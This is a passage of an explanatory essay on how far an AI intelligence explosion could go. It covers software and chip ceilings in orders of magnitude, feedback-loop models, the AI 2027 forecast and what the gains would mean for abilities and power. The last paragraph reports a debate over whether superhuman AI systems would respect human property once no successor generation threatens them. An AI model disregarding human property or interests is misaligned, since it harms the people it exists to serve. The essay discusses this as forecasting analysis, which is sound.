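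*GATE* also considers much lower ceilings, from a 50-fold to a 100-million-fold improvement over 2025 software, or 1.7 to 8 OOMs. Part of the reasoning is that algorithms have improved by about 4 OOMs since 2014, and that another 4 seem more likely than not. Comparison with human learning gives about 12 OOMs, based on an estimate in one of *GATE*'s sources that a system able to do all human work will need 10³⁶ FLOP of training. *GATE*'s whole range lies below the 9 to 19 OOMs in Forethought's gradual version. If *GATE*'s range is right, no software explosion can produce ten years of progress.

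*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a result similar to Forethought's by a different method. Its model compares two effects of a small improvement in AI: how much it raises the productivity of further research, and how much harder it makes finding the next improvement. The first divided by the second is the reproduction number, which is analogous to the one used for the spread of a disease. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle when this number is above 1, and to a smaller one when it is below 1.

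Burtsev assumes that research productivity falls in proportion to (1 − x/X)^β, where x is the current level of capability, X is its limit, and β sets how sharply research gets harder near the limit. As x approaches X, the difficulty of further progress rises without bound, so the reproduction number must drop below 1 before AI reaches the limit. Burtsev uses the term "finite runway" for the distance available for self-amplifying progress.

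Let a be the strength of the feedback when every AI-made improvement is used in the next system. If X is 1, the amplification ends a fraction 1 − β/a of the way to the limit. This fraction has the same form as the 1 − 1/r in Forethought's model, with a/β in place of r. Burtsev sets β at 2, so the amplification ends about a third of the way to the limit when a is 3, and two-thirds of the way when a is 6.

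Burtsev's simulations keep the limit fixed and change only the strength of the feedback, *a*. They measure the time from artificial general intelligence, placed halfway to the limit, to superintelligence, placed at 80%. This takes 72 years without feedback, 12 years when *a* is 3, 2.7 years when *a* is 6, and less than six months when *a* is 15. These times are illustrative, because Burtsev chose the values of *a* to show different kinds of behaviour and nobody has measured *a*.

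The limit in this model applies to one research paradigm. A new architecture or scientific idea could raise it, which would immediately increase the reproduction number and might start a second period of amplification. If progress came in several such episodes, with pauses between them, the total headroom could be large even though each episode used little of it.

### When training time ends the acceleration first

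Software can't double every five hours if each improvement requires a three-month training run. In the retraining version of Forethought's model, the company therefore uses part of its software gains to shorten the runs. Training time must halve each time progress becomes twice as fast. If software previously had to double five times before progress became twice as fast, it now has to double six times.

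In the example with an r of 2.4 and a ceiling at 11 OOMs, this lowers the top speed from 55 to 34 times the starting speed. The overall forecast barely changes, partly because the same rule works in reverse. Once progress slows, the company can let training take longer and put the savings into capability.

This version still assumes that training can become as short as necessary. A run that took three months at the start of the example would have to take less than three days at the peak. Burtsev's model instead has a fixed delay before an improvement in AI makes research more productive. A small improvement can then multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle, however much research a company does. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, it can at most double every six months.

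Ord's analysis centres on this delay, the generation time. In an example Ord takes from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point computers have become infinitely fast.

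The result depends entirely on the time per step shrinking towards zero. If every step takes at least a day, only a finite number fit into any finite period, and capability stays finite no matter how much each step adds. Ord proves that when AI improves in separate steps, its capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the step times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. The gains don't need to grow from one step to the next.

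The argument also applies to finite explosions. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign the tools around it in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they soon run out of gains if the slower parts stay the same.

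If each generation brings the same percentage improvement, Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would go through the following phases:

1. Human researchers drive steady exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the research and generation times fall, so the growth rate rises.
3. Generation times reach their minimum. Growth continues exponentially at the new, much higher rate but no longer accelerates.
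4. AI approaches the ceiling, and growth slows until it stops.

In Forethought's model, acceleration ends when r falls to 1, and the distance to the ceiling determines when that happens. In Ord's phases, acceleration ends when generation times stop falling, which could happen while the ceiling is still many orders of magnitude away. In that case, the ceiling determines how long the fast growth lasts but not how fast it gets.

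For example, suppose that each generation takes three months, the shortest time possible, and makes training ten times as efficient. Software would then gain 4 OOMs a year, however far away the ceiling was. It would reach a ceiling 6 OOMs away in 1.5 years, 11 OOMs away in 2.75 years, or 16 OOMs away in 4 years. If the shortest possible generation were one month, these times would fall by two-thirds.

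A minimum generation time also puts the most extreme forecasts in doubt. Ten years of progress within one year requires 80 software doublings, which correspond in the model to 40 doublings of training efficiency. With four generations in the year, each would have to make training about 1,000 times as efficient as the one before, or about 10 times if there were twelve. Improvements that don't require a new training run, such as better tools around a model, could supply some of this, but they would have to continue after the easy ones had been made.

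## What the totals imply for explosion scenarios

Once software nears its ceiling, further progress has to come from better chips and then from more of them. The size of an explosion therefore depends on how many of the three feedback loops (software, chip technology and chip production) AI has taken over. The total for each kind of explosion is the sum of the headroom in its loops, but calculating the largest totals also requires a figure for the headroom in chip production.

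### The headroom for chip production

Davidson and colleagues measure chip production by the energy available to run the chips:

1. In early 2025, data centres used 1% to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10% to 20% of that. AI chips therefore used 0.1% to 0.3% of all electricity.
2. AI's share could perhaps rise 100-fold, to between 10% and 30%.
3. Solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold.
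4. Together these allow 100 × 3,000 = 300,000 times as much energy for AI chips. This is 5.5 OOMs, which Davidson and colleagues give as about 5.
5. Collecting all the sun's energy in space would add another factor of a billion, or 9 OOMs.

The last step is easy to check, because the Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the sun's light. The third step would multiply the world's energy use, now roughly 20 terawatts, by 3,000, to about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. This may be physically possible, but people who want to keep farms, forests and a stable climate probably wouldn't allow it. If the energy supply didn't grow, chip production could add only the 2 OOMs from AI's larger share.

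### Adding the parts

With chip production included, effective compute is the product of software efficiency, FLOP per joule and joules, so their OOMs add. The February figures give 10¹³ × 10⁶ × 10⁵ = 10²⁴, or 24 OOMs. The last column of the table uses Forethought's August range for software, 6 to 16 OOMs, and a range for chip technology from the CMOS limit (2 OOMs) to the Landauer limit (6 OOMs).

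| Kind of explosion | February 2025 | March 2025 | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 OOMs | 12 OOMs | 6 to 16 OOMs |
| AI-technology | 19 | 18 | 8 to 22 |
| Full-stack, energy from Earth | 24 | 23 | 13 to 27 |
| Full-stack, all the sun's energy | 33 | 32 | 22 to 36 |

Adding the factors is valid only if no gain is counted in two of them. A switch to lower numerical precision could appear in both the software and the chip figures, because it needs both better algorithms and suitable chips. Going from 16 bits to the 8 assumed in the Landauer calculation would then count 0.6 OOMs twice, and going from 16 to 4 would count 1.2 twice. This overlap is small compared with the total of 19 OOMs, and rounding lowers the total by a similar amount, since the unrounded figures for chip technology and chip production, 6.5 and 5.5, add up to 12 OOMs rather than the published 11.

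Adding the hardware and software gains also assumes that a software gain is worth the same on any amount of hardware. The Transformer's growing advantage at larger scales suggests otherwise. If the advantages of future algorithms also grow with scale, better chips would increase the software gains, and the sum would be too low.

The total for an AI-technology explosion is the least reliable of the four, because FLOP per joule is a poor measure of what a fixed number of chip factories could add.

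Measured in the GPT-sized jumps that Davidson and colleagues use, software would add four jumps, chip technology about two, and chip production another two to five, depending on whether the energy comes from Earth or space. For comparison, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective training compute grew by 5 to 6 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4, or about 7 with improvements made after the main training run. Over those roughly four years, models went from generating barely coherent text to answering questions fluently on most subjects.

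### Why chip gains arrive later

A company can copy better software onto all its chips as soon as training ends, but a better chip design adds no computing power until factories have made the new chips. If a new design does ten times as much computing on the same power, and factories can replace a quarter of the installed chips each year, the full tenfold gain takes four years.

| Years after printing begins | Share of chips replaced | Total compute | Gain |
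|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 0 OOMs |
| 1 | 25% | 0.75 + 2.5 = 3.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.25 + 7.5 = 7.75 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 100% | 10 | 1 |

In those four years, a company could complete 16 training runs of three months each. For this reason, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) focuses on software. It accompanies *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI.

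Half of the gain comes in the first year, because even a small number of the new chips outperforms all the old ones. Slow replacement also matters less if designs keep improving. If a design ten times better arrived every year and the factories switched to it immediately, total compute would soon grow tenfold a year, though it would stay about 0.6 OOMs below what a stock of only the newest chips could provide. The pace of the chip loop then depends mainly on how long each new design takes to develop and prepare for production.

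The time a hardware improvement takes to reach production varies a lot. Factories can often make a new NVIDIA design without delay, but a better ASML machine has to be built and installed first, and new materials can take much longer. Davidson and colleagues expect developers to use up the quickest improvements first, starting with software, then chip designs that need no new equipment. They expect AI to have advanced by the time the slowest steps matter and to be able to help shorten them, so they don't think those steps will determine the overall speed of progress.

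Nobody knows how short the lags in chip production could become. Davidson and colleagues point out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and each new fly has a brain. So matter can organise itself into new computing devices that quickly. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and general-purpose chips might take longer to make.

### The odds that progress accelerates

Large headroom for effective compute leads to an intelligence explosion only if the feedback loops driving AI progress are strong enough. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress on its own. Davidson and colleagues add estimates for the loops combined.

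| Loop | Chance of acceleration alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | 80% | 90% |

For software, the evidence is the estimate of r, which is uncertain but centred slightly above 1. The record looks better for chip technology, where each doubling of all research inputs has produced about five doublings of computing per dollar. AI would supply only the cognitive part of those inputs, and returns will worsen as chips approach physical limits, but the figure could fall a long way before reaching one.

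The argument for accelerating growth is simplest for chip production. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chips, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots then makes growth accelerate. Scarce raw materials could prevent this, but in the past innovation has more than made up for shortages.

Davidson and colleagues give combined odds of 75% for the first two loops and 90% for all three. If any one loop were enough by itself and the loops were independent, the odds would be higher: 1 − 0.5 × 0.35 = 83% for the first two and 97% for all three. Davidson and colleagues therefore implicitly assume that the loops tend to succeed or fail together, which is reasonable, since a general difficulty in automating research would weaken all of them.

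But two feedback loops can also sustain acceleration together when neither could alone. Suppose doubling cumulative software research yields 0.6 doublings of software efficiency, and doubling cumulative chip research, in a separate industry, yields 0.6 doublings of chip performance. AI labour depends on software multiplied by compute, so doubling both research efforts yields 1.2 doublings of labour, and progress accelerates once the new chips are in use.

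*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, develops this idea into a general model. In the model, research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

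In a simple simulation fitted to recent trends, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Real progress would reach one of the ceilings first. The result suggests that an explosion could use the chip headroom long before AI has automated the chip industry. Bottlenecks don't change this result as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

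Burtsev finds something similar among organisations. If companies share their improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even when no single company is.

There are two general reasons for caution. First, Davidson and colleagues leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so they expect the true odds of acceleration to be lower than their estimate. Second, the usual test for acceleration compares past growth in software with past growth in research inputs. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that many AI researchers working in parallel may achieve much less than this test implies.

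### Gradual, bumpy and rapid scenarios

Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios that they consider fairly plausible.

| Scenario | Software alone | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | too weak to accelerate, even with better chips | a full-stack explosion that starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and ends up extremely fast |
| Bumpy | a rapid explosion that slows after about 3 OOMs | explosions in chip technology or the full stack that start fairly slowly and end up extremely fast |
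| Rapid | an explosion of 6 OOMs or more within months | chip technology and production take over before progress noticeably slows |

The gradual scenario requires little headroom at first but a great deal later. At the recent pace of about one OOM a year, covering the full 23 OOMs would take about 23 years. Effective compute in this scenario eventually doubles in months or less, but only because the ceilings are high enough to give growth room to accelerate. If chip production could add only 2 OOMs instead of 5, growth would have less time to speed up.

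In the bumpy scenario, software progress slows after 3 OOMs, well short of its estimated ceiling. Even the bottom of Forethought's August range leaves room for 6 OOMs, so the slowdown must come from diminishing returns, a shortage of experiments, or a ceiling lower than Forethought expects. Diminishing returns are quite likely in Forethought's own model. At the median r of 1.2 and a ceiling of 11 OOMs, software gains about 4 OOMs in the first year, and progress is slowing by then. This is closer to the bumpy scenario than to the rapid one. Erdil and Barnett expect a software explosion to end within one OOM, which would be closer to the gradual scenario.

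The rapid scenario requires both a high software ceiling and a software explosion that produces AI capable enough to shorten the time needed to print chips and build factories. Otherwise, the later loops would start as slowly as in the bumpy scenario. The AI would have to solve practical manufacturing problems within months, using existing machines and laboratories.

The odds in the previous table give a rough idea of how likely each path is. If every combination of loops that includes an accelerating one also accelerates, there is a 50% chance that software alone is enough for progress to accelerate, a 25% chance that acceleration also requires better chips, and a 15% chance that it requires the full stack. The gradual scenario corresponds to the 15%. The 50% covers both the bumpy and the rapid scenarios, and the split between them depends largely on how long r stays above 1.

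Davidson and colleagues note that few people have thought about strategy for the gradual and bumpy scenarios, in which clearly superhuman AI arrives only after long delays and a large industrial expansion.

### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* describes a rapid scenario in which AI automates coding in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by December. An industrial explosion follows in 2028, with robots building more robots. For the software part, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long humans alone would take to get from each milestone to the next on a fixed stock of chips, then divide by how much AI speeds up the work.

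| Milestone | Speed-up of software research | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | — |

The last gap would take humans 95 years, but it takes about two months with research going 250 to 2,000 times as fast. The whole progression takes about a year in the median forecast. However, the 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and the 95-year estimate has a range of 2.4 to a million years. The rapid scenario is therefore the forecast's central case, but the other two are not ruled out. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast relies heavily on intuition.

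They say explicitly that the forecast needs a high ceiling. They consider *GATE*'s default maximum of a 10,000-fold software gain, or 4 OOMs, far too low, and note that an earlier model of Davidson's had a default of 12 OOMs. Their figures also imply much higher returns than Forethought assumes, with an r of about 4 rather than 1.2. In Forethought's model, an r of 4 would keep progress accelerating for three-quarters of the distance to the ceiling, instead of one-sixth.

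The disagreement is mostly about new abilities. Forethought doubles its estimate of r to allow for software that makes AI more capable as well as more efficient. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this is not enough, because old methods might never reach some of the new abilities. They argue that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. The example shows that some abilities are beyond the reach of old methods, but it doesn't show how often software research produces such abilities, so it can't support an r of 4 in particular.

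Lifland has since come to expect somewhat slower progress. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, he gives a median of two years from automated coding to superintelligence, with a one-in-five chance that it takes more than about ten. Ten years would be enough for several generations of chips, so the slow end of his forecast overlaps with the bumpy scenario. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the original models behind *AI 2027*, puts full automation of coding three to five years later than they did, largely because it predicts a smaller speed-up from AI in the years before full automation.

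### From orders of magnitude to abilities

A total in OOMs gives little idea of what the new systems could do. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes a conversion for software gains made after AI research is fully automated. Each OOM brings three things at once:

- about 3 times as many copies of the AI (half an OOM)
- 1.25 times the speed
- an improvement in skill of 1.2 standard deviations, measured on the spread of ability among people in a profession

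Greenblatt's median forecast for the first year is 6 orders of magnitude. This gives 1,000 times the copies, about 4 times the speed and 7 standard deviations of skill.

The estimate of skill gained per OOM comes from a few comparisons. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams designed for people, with perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 also each improved by about one standard deviation on programming and mathematics contests. Studies of brain size and IQ suggest a larger gain, between 2 and 6 standard deviations per OOM, as do results from an AI that learned the board game Go. Greenblatt settles on slightly more than 1 standard deviation per OOM and stresses that the error bars are huge.

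At full automation, Greenblatt imagines a company running 20,000 copies of an AI that is about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. The copies run at 50 times human speed, so together they provide as much labour as a million people. The table applies the conversion to four gains. The 11-OOM gain is the middle of Forethought's software range, and the 19-OOM gain is the February total for software and chip technology.

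| Gain | Copies and speed | Labour in human equivalents | Gain in skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 63,000 at 63 times human speed | 4 million | 1.2 standard deviations |
| 6 OOMs | 20 million at about 200 times | 4 billion | 7.2 |
| 11 OOMs | 6 billion at 580 times | 4 trillion | 13 |
| 19 OOMs | 63 trillion at 3,500 times | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 23 |

In the first row, a gain of one OOM turns a very good researcher into one slightly better than anyone alive and gives the company four times as much labour. Erdil and Barnett expect no more than this from a software explosion. The company would be very productive, but people would probably still be able to understand its work.

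Even six OOMs would produce AI systems about 11 standard deviations above the median human in a profession. The best person in a profession of two million is about 5 above the median, and Greenblatt guesses that human ability can't go much beyond 7 to 9, even with an enormous number of people to choose from. The systems would also supply about as much labour as half the world's population. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 50% chance that they could transform technology within a year as thoroughly as advanced atom-by-atom manufacturing would. The rapid scenario needs progress on that scale to shorten the delays in making chips.

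At 11 OOMs the conversion stops making sense. These systems would be almost 18 standard deviations above the median human. If ability really followed a normal distribution that far out, fewer than one person in 10⁶⁹ would match them, so the number is no longer a meaningful comparison with people. The labour figure is also implausible. If each human-equivalent worker starts out using 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the middle estimate for the brain, then running four trillion of them on the same chips leaves each with less than 3 × 10⁸ FLOP per second. A mind far beyond any human's would have to run on roughly the computing power of a late-1990s desktop.

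Applying the conversion to the 19 OOMs raises a further problem, because 6 of them come from chips. Greenblatt designed the conversion for better algorithms, which can make an AI smarter, faster and cheaper together. Better chips alone would divide their gains differently among the three. We can safely conclude from the last two rows only that the middle of the published range is far beyond anything we can describe by comparison with human workers.

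Even at 6 OOMs, extra ability might bring little benefit in some fields. The best AI researchers achieve much more than good ones, so the returns to skill don't seem to diminish within the human range. Nobody knows whether they diminish above that range. Extra copies of an AI can't make up for a lack of skill. Tadepalli objects to models in which enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

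The conversion also gives a rough estimate of the headroom *AI 2027* needs. Lifland defines superintelligence as leading the best human by twice as much as the best human leads the median. If the best human is 5 standard deviations above the median, superintelligence is 10 above the best human. At Greenblatt's rate, an AI that starts slightly below the best human would need about 9 OOMs to reach superintelligence. This fits within a ceiling of 11 OOMs but not one of 6, so near the bottom of Forethought's range, a software explosion would end before superintelligence and the remaining gains would have to come from chips. A developer could lower the requirement somewhat by using more of its software gains for skill and less for speed and copies.

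### Ceilings below the limits of intelligence

People sometimes assume that an intelligence explosion would continue until AI was as intelligent as anything can be. Besides the limits of neural networks, gaps in the training data and weaknesses in the AI that starts the explosion, Ord lists three other ceilings that could stop it:

1. **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. It could still lose an unfair game and would be unable to predict chaotic systems.
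2. **Resources.** The solar system has one star, while the galaxy has about 200 billion. Spreading to other stars would be slow.
3. **The kind of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.

The published totals cover some of these ceilings but not others. For chip technology, the estimates range from 2 OOMs for the best possible chip of today's kind to 6 OOMs for a more fundamental physical limit. The 33-OOM total is limited to the energy of one star. Using every star in the galaxy would add another 11 OOMs, but even light takes tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy. The software figures depend mostly on how far algorithms can improve, and nobody has quantified the ceilings set by training data or the starting AI.

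Progress stops at whichever ceiling is lowest at the time. A software explosion could end with most of the theoretical headroom unused because it reached the limits of neural networks or lacked data on some subjects. Progress might resume years later, when new chips or a new kind of algorithm arrived, which would look like the bumpy scenario. Ord also points out that explosions need not all end at the same level. Two companies with the same number of chips could reach different ceilings if they started with different methods and data.

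An AI at such a ceiling could still be far more capable than any person, but it would be wrong to assume that it knows everything or reasons perfectly. People who plan on that assumption might rely on it to solve problems it can't, or give up on safeguards that would hold.

### The stopping point and who holds power

A software explosion would favour whoever owns the most AI chips and the best algorithms when it starts. Most of these chips are in the United States, so Davidson and colleagues expect it to happen there, perhaps within a single company. If progress needs better chips, the firms that design and make them gain influence, and so do Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would also need mines, power stations and construction on a huge scale. This scenario would spread power most widely, and China and the Gulf states could play a large part in it because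 they can build quickly.

The software ceiling helps determine which of these happens. A company's software lead can't exceed the headroom. If software progress stops after 3 OOMs, rivals can reach the same ceiling while the leader waits for new chips that other firms and countries control. If software can gain 11 OOMs within a year or two, a company that starts a few months ahead might get too far ahead for anyone else to compete, and might also be able to build its own supply chain before the others catch up.

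The limits of AI progress could matter to humans even after AI has overtaken them. In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan describes earlier guest Guive Assadi's argument that AI systems would respect human property. Each generation of AI would expect a better one to replace it, so it would want a rule that protects the obsolete. Lifland objects that intelligence has limits, so eventually no better generation will come. Filan replies that reaching those limits might take ages, but Lifland expects it to happen sooner. If the limits are close, AI would soon reach a generation with no successors to fear, and that generation would lack this reason to respect human property.
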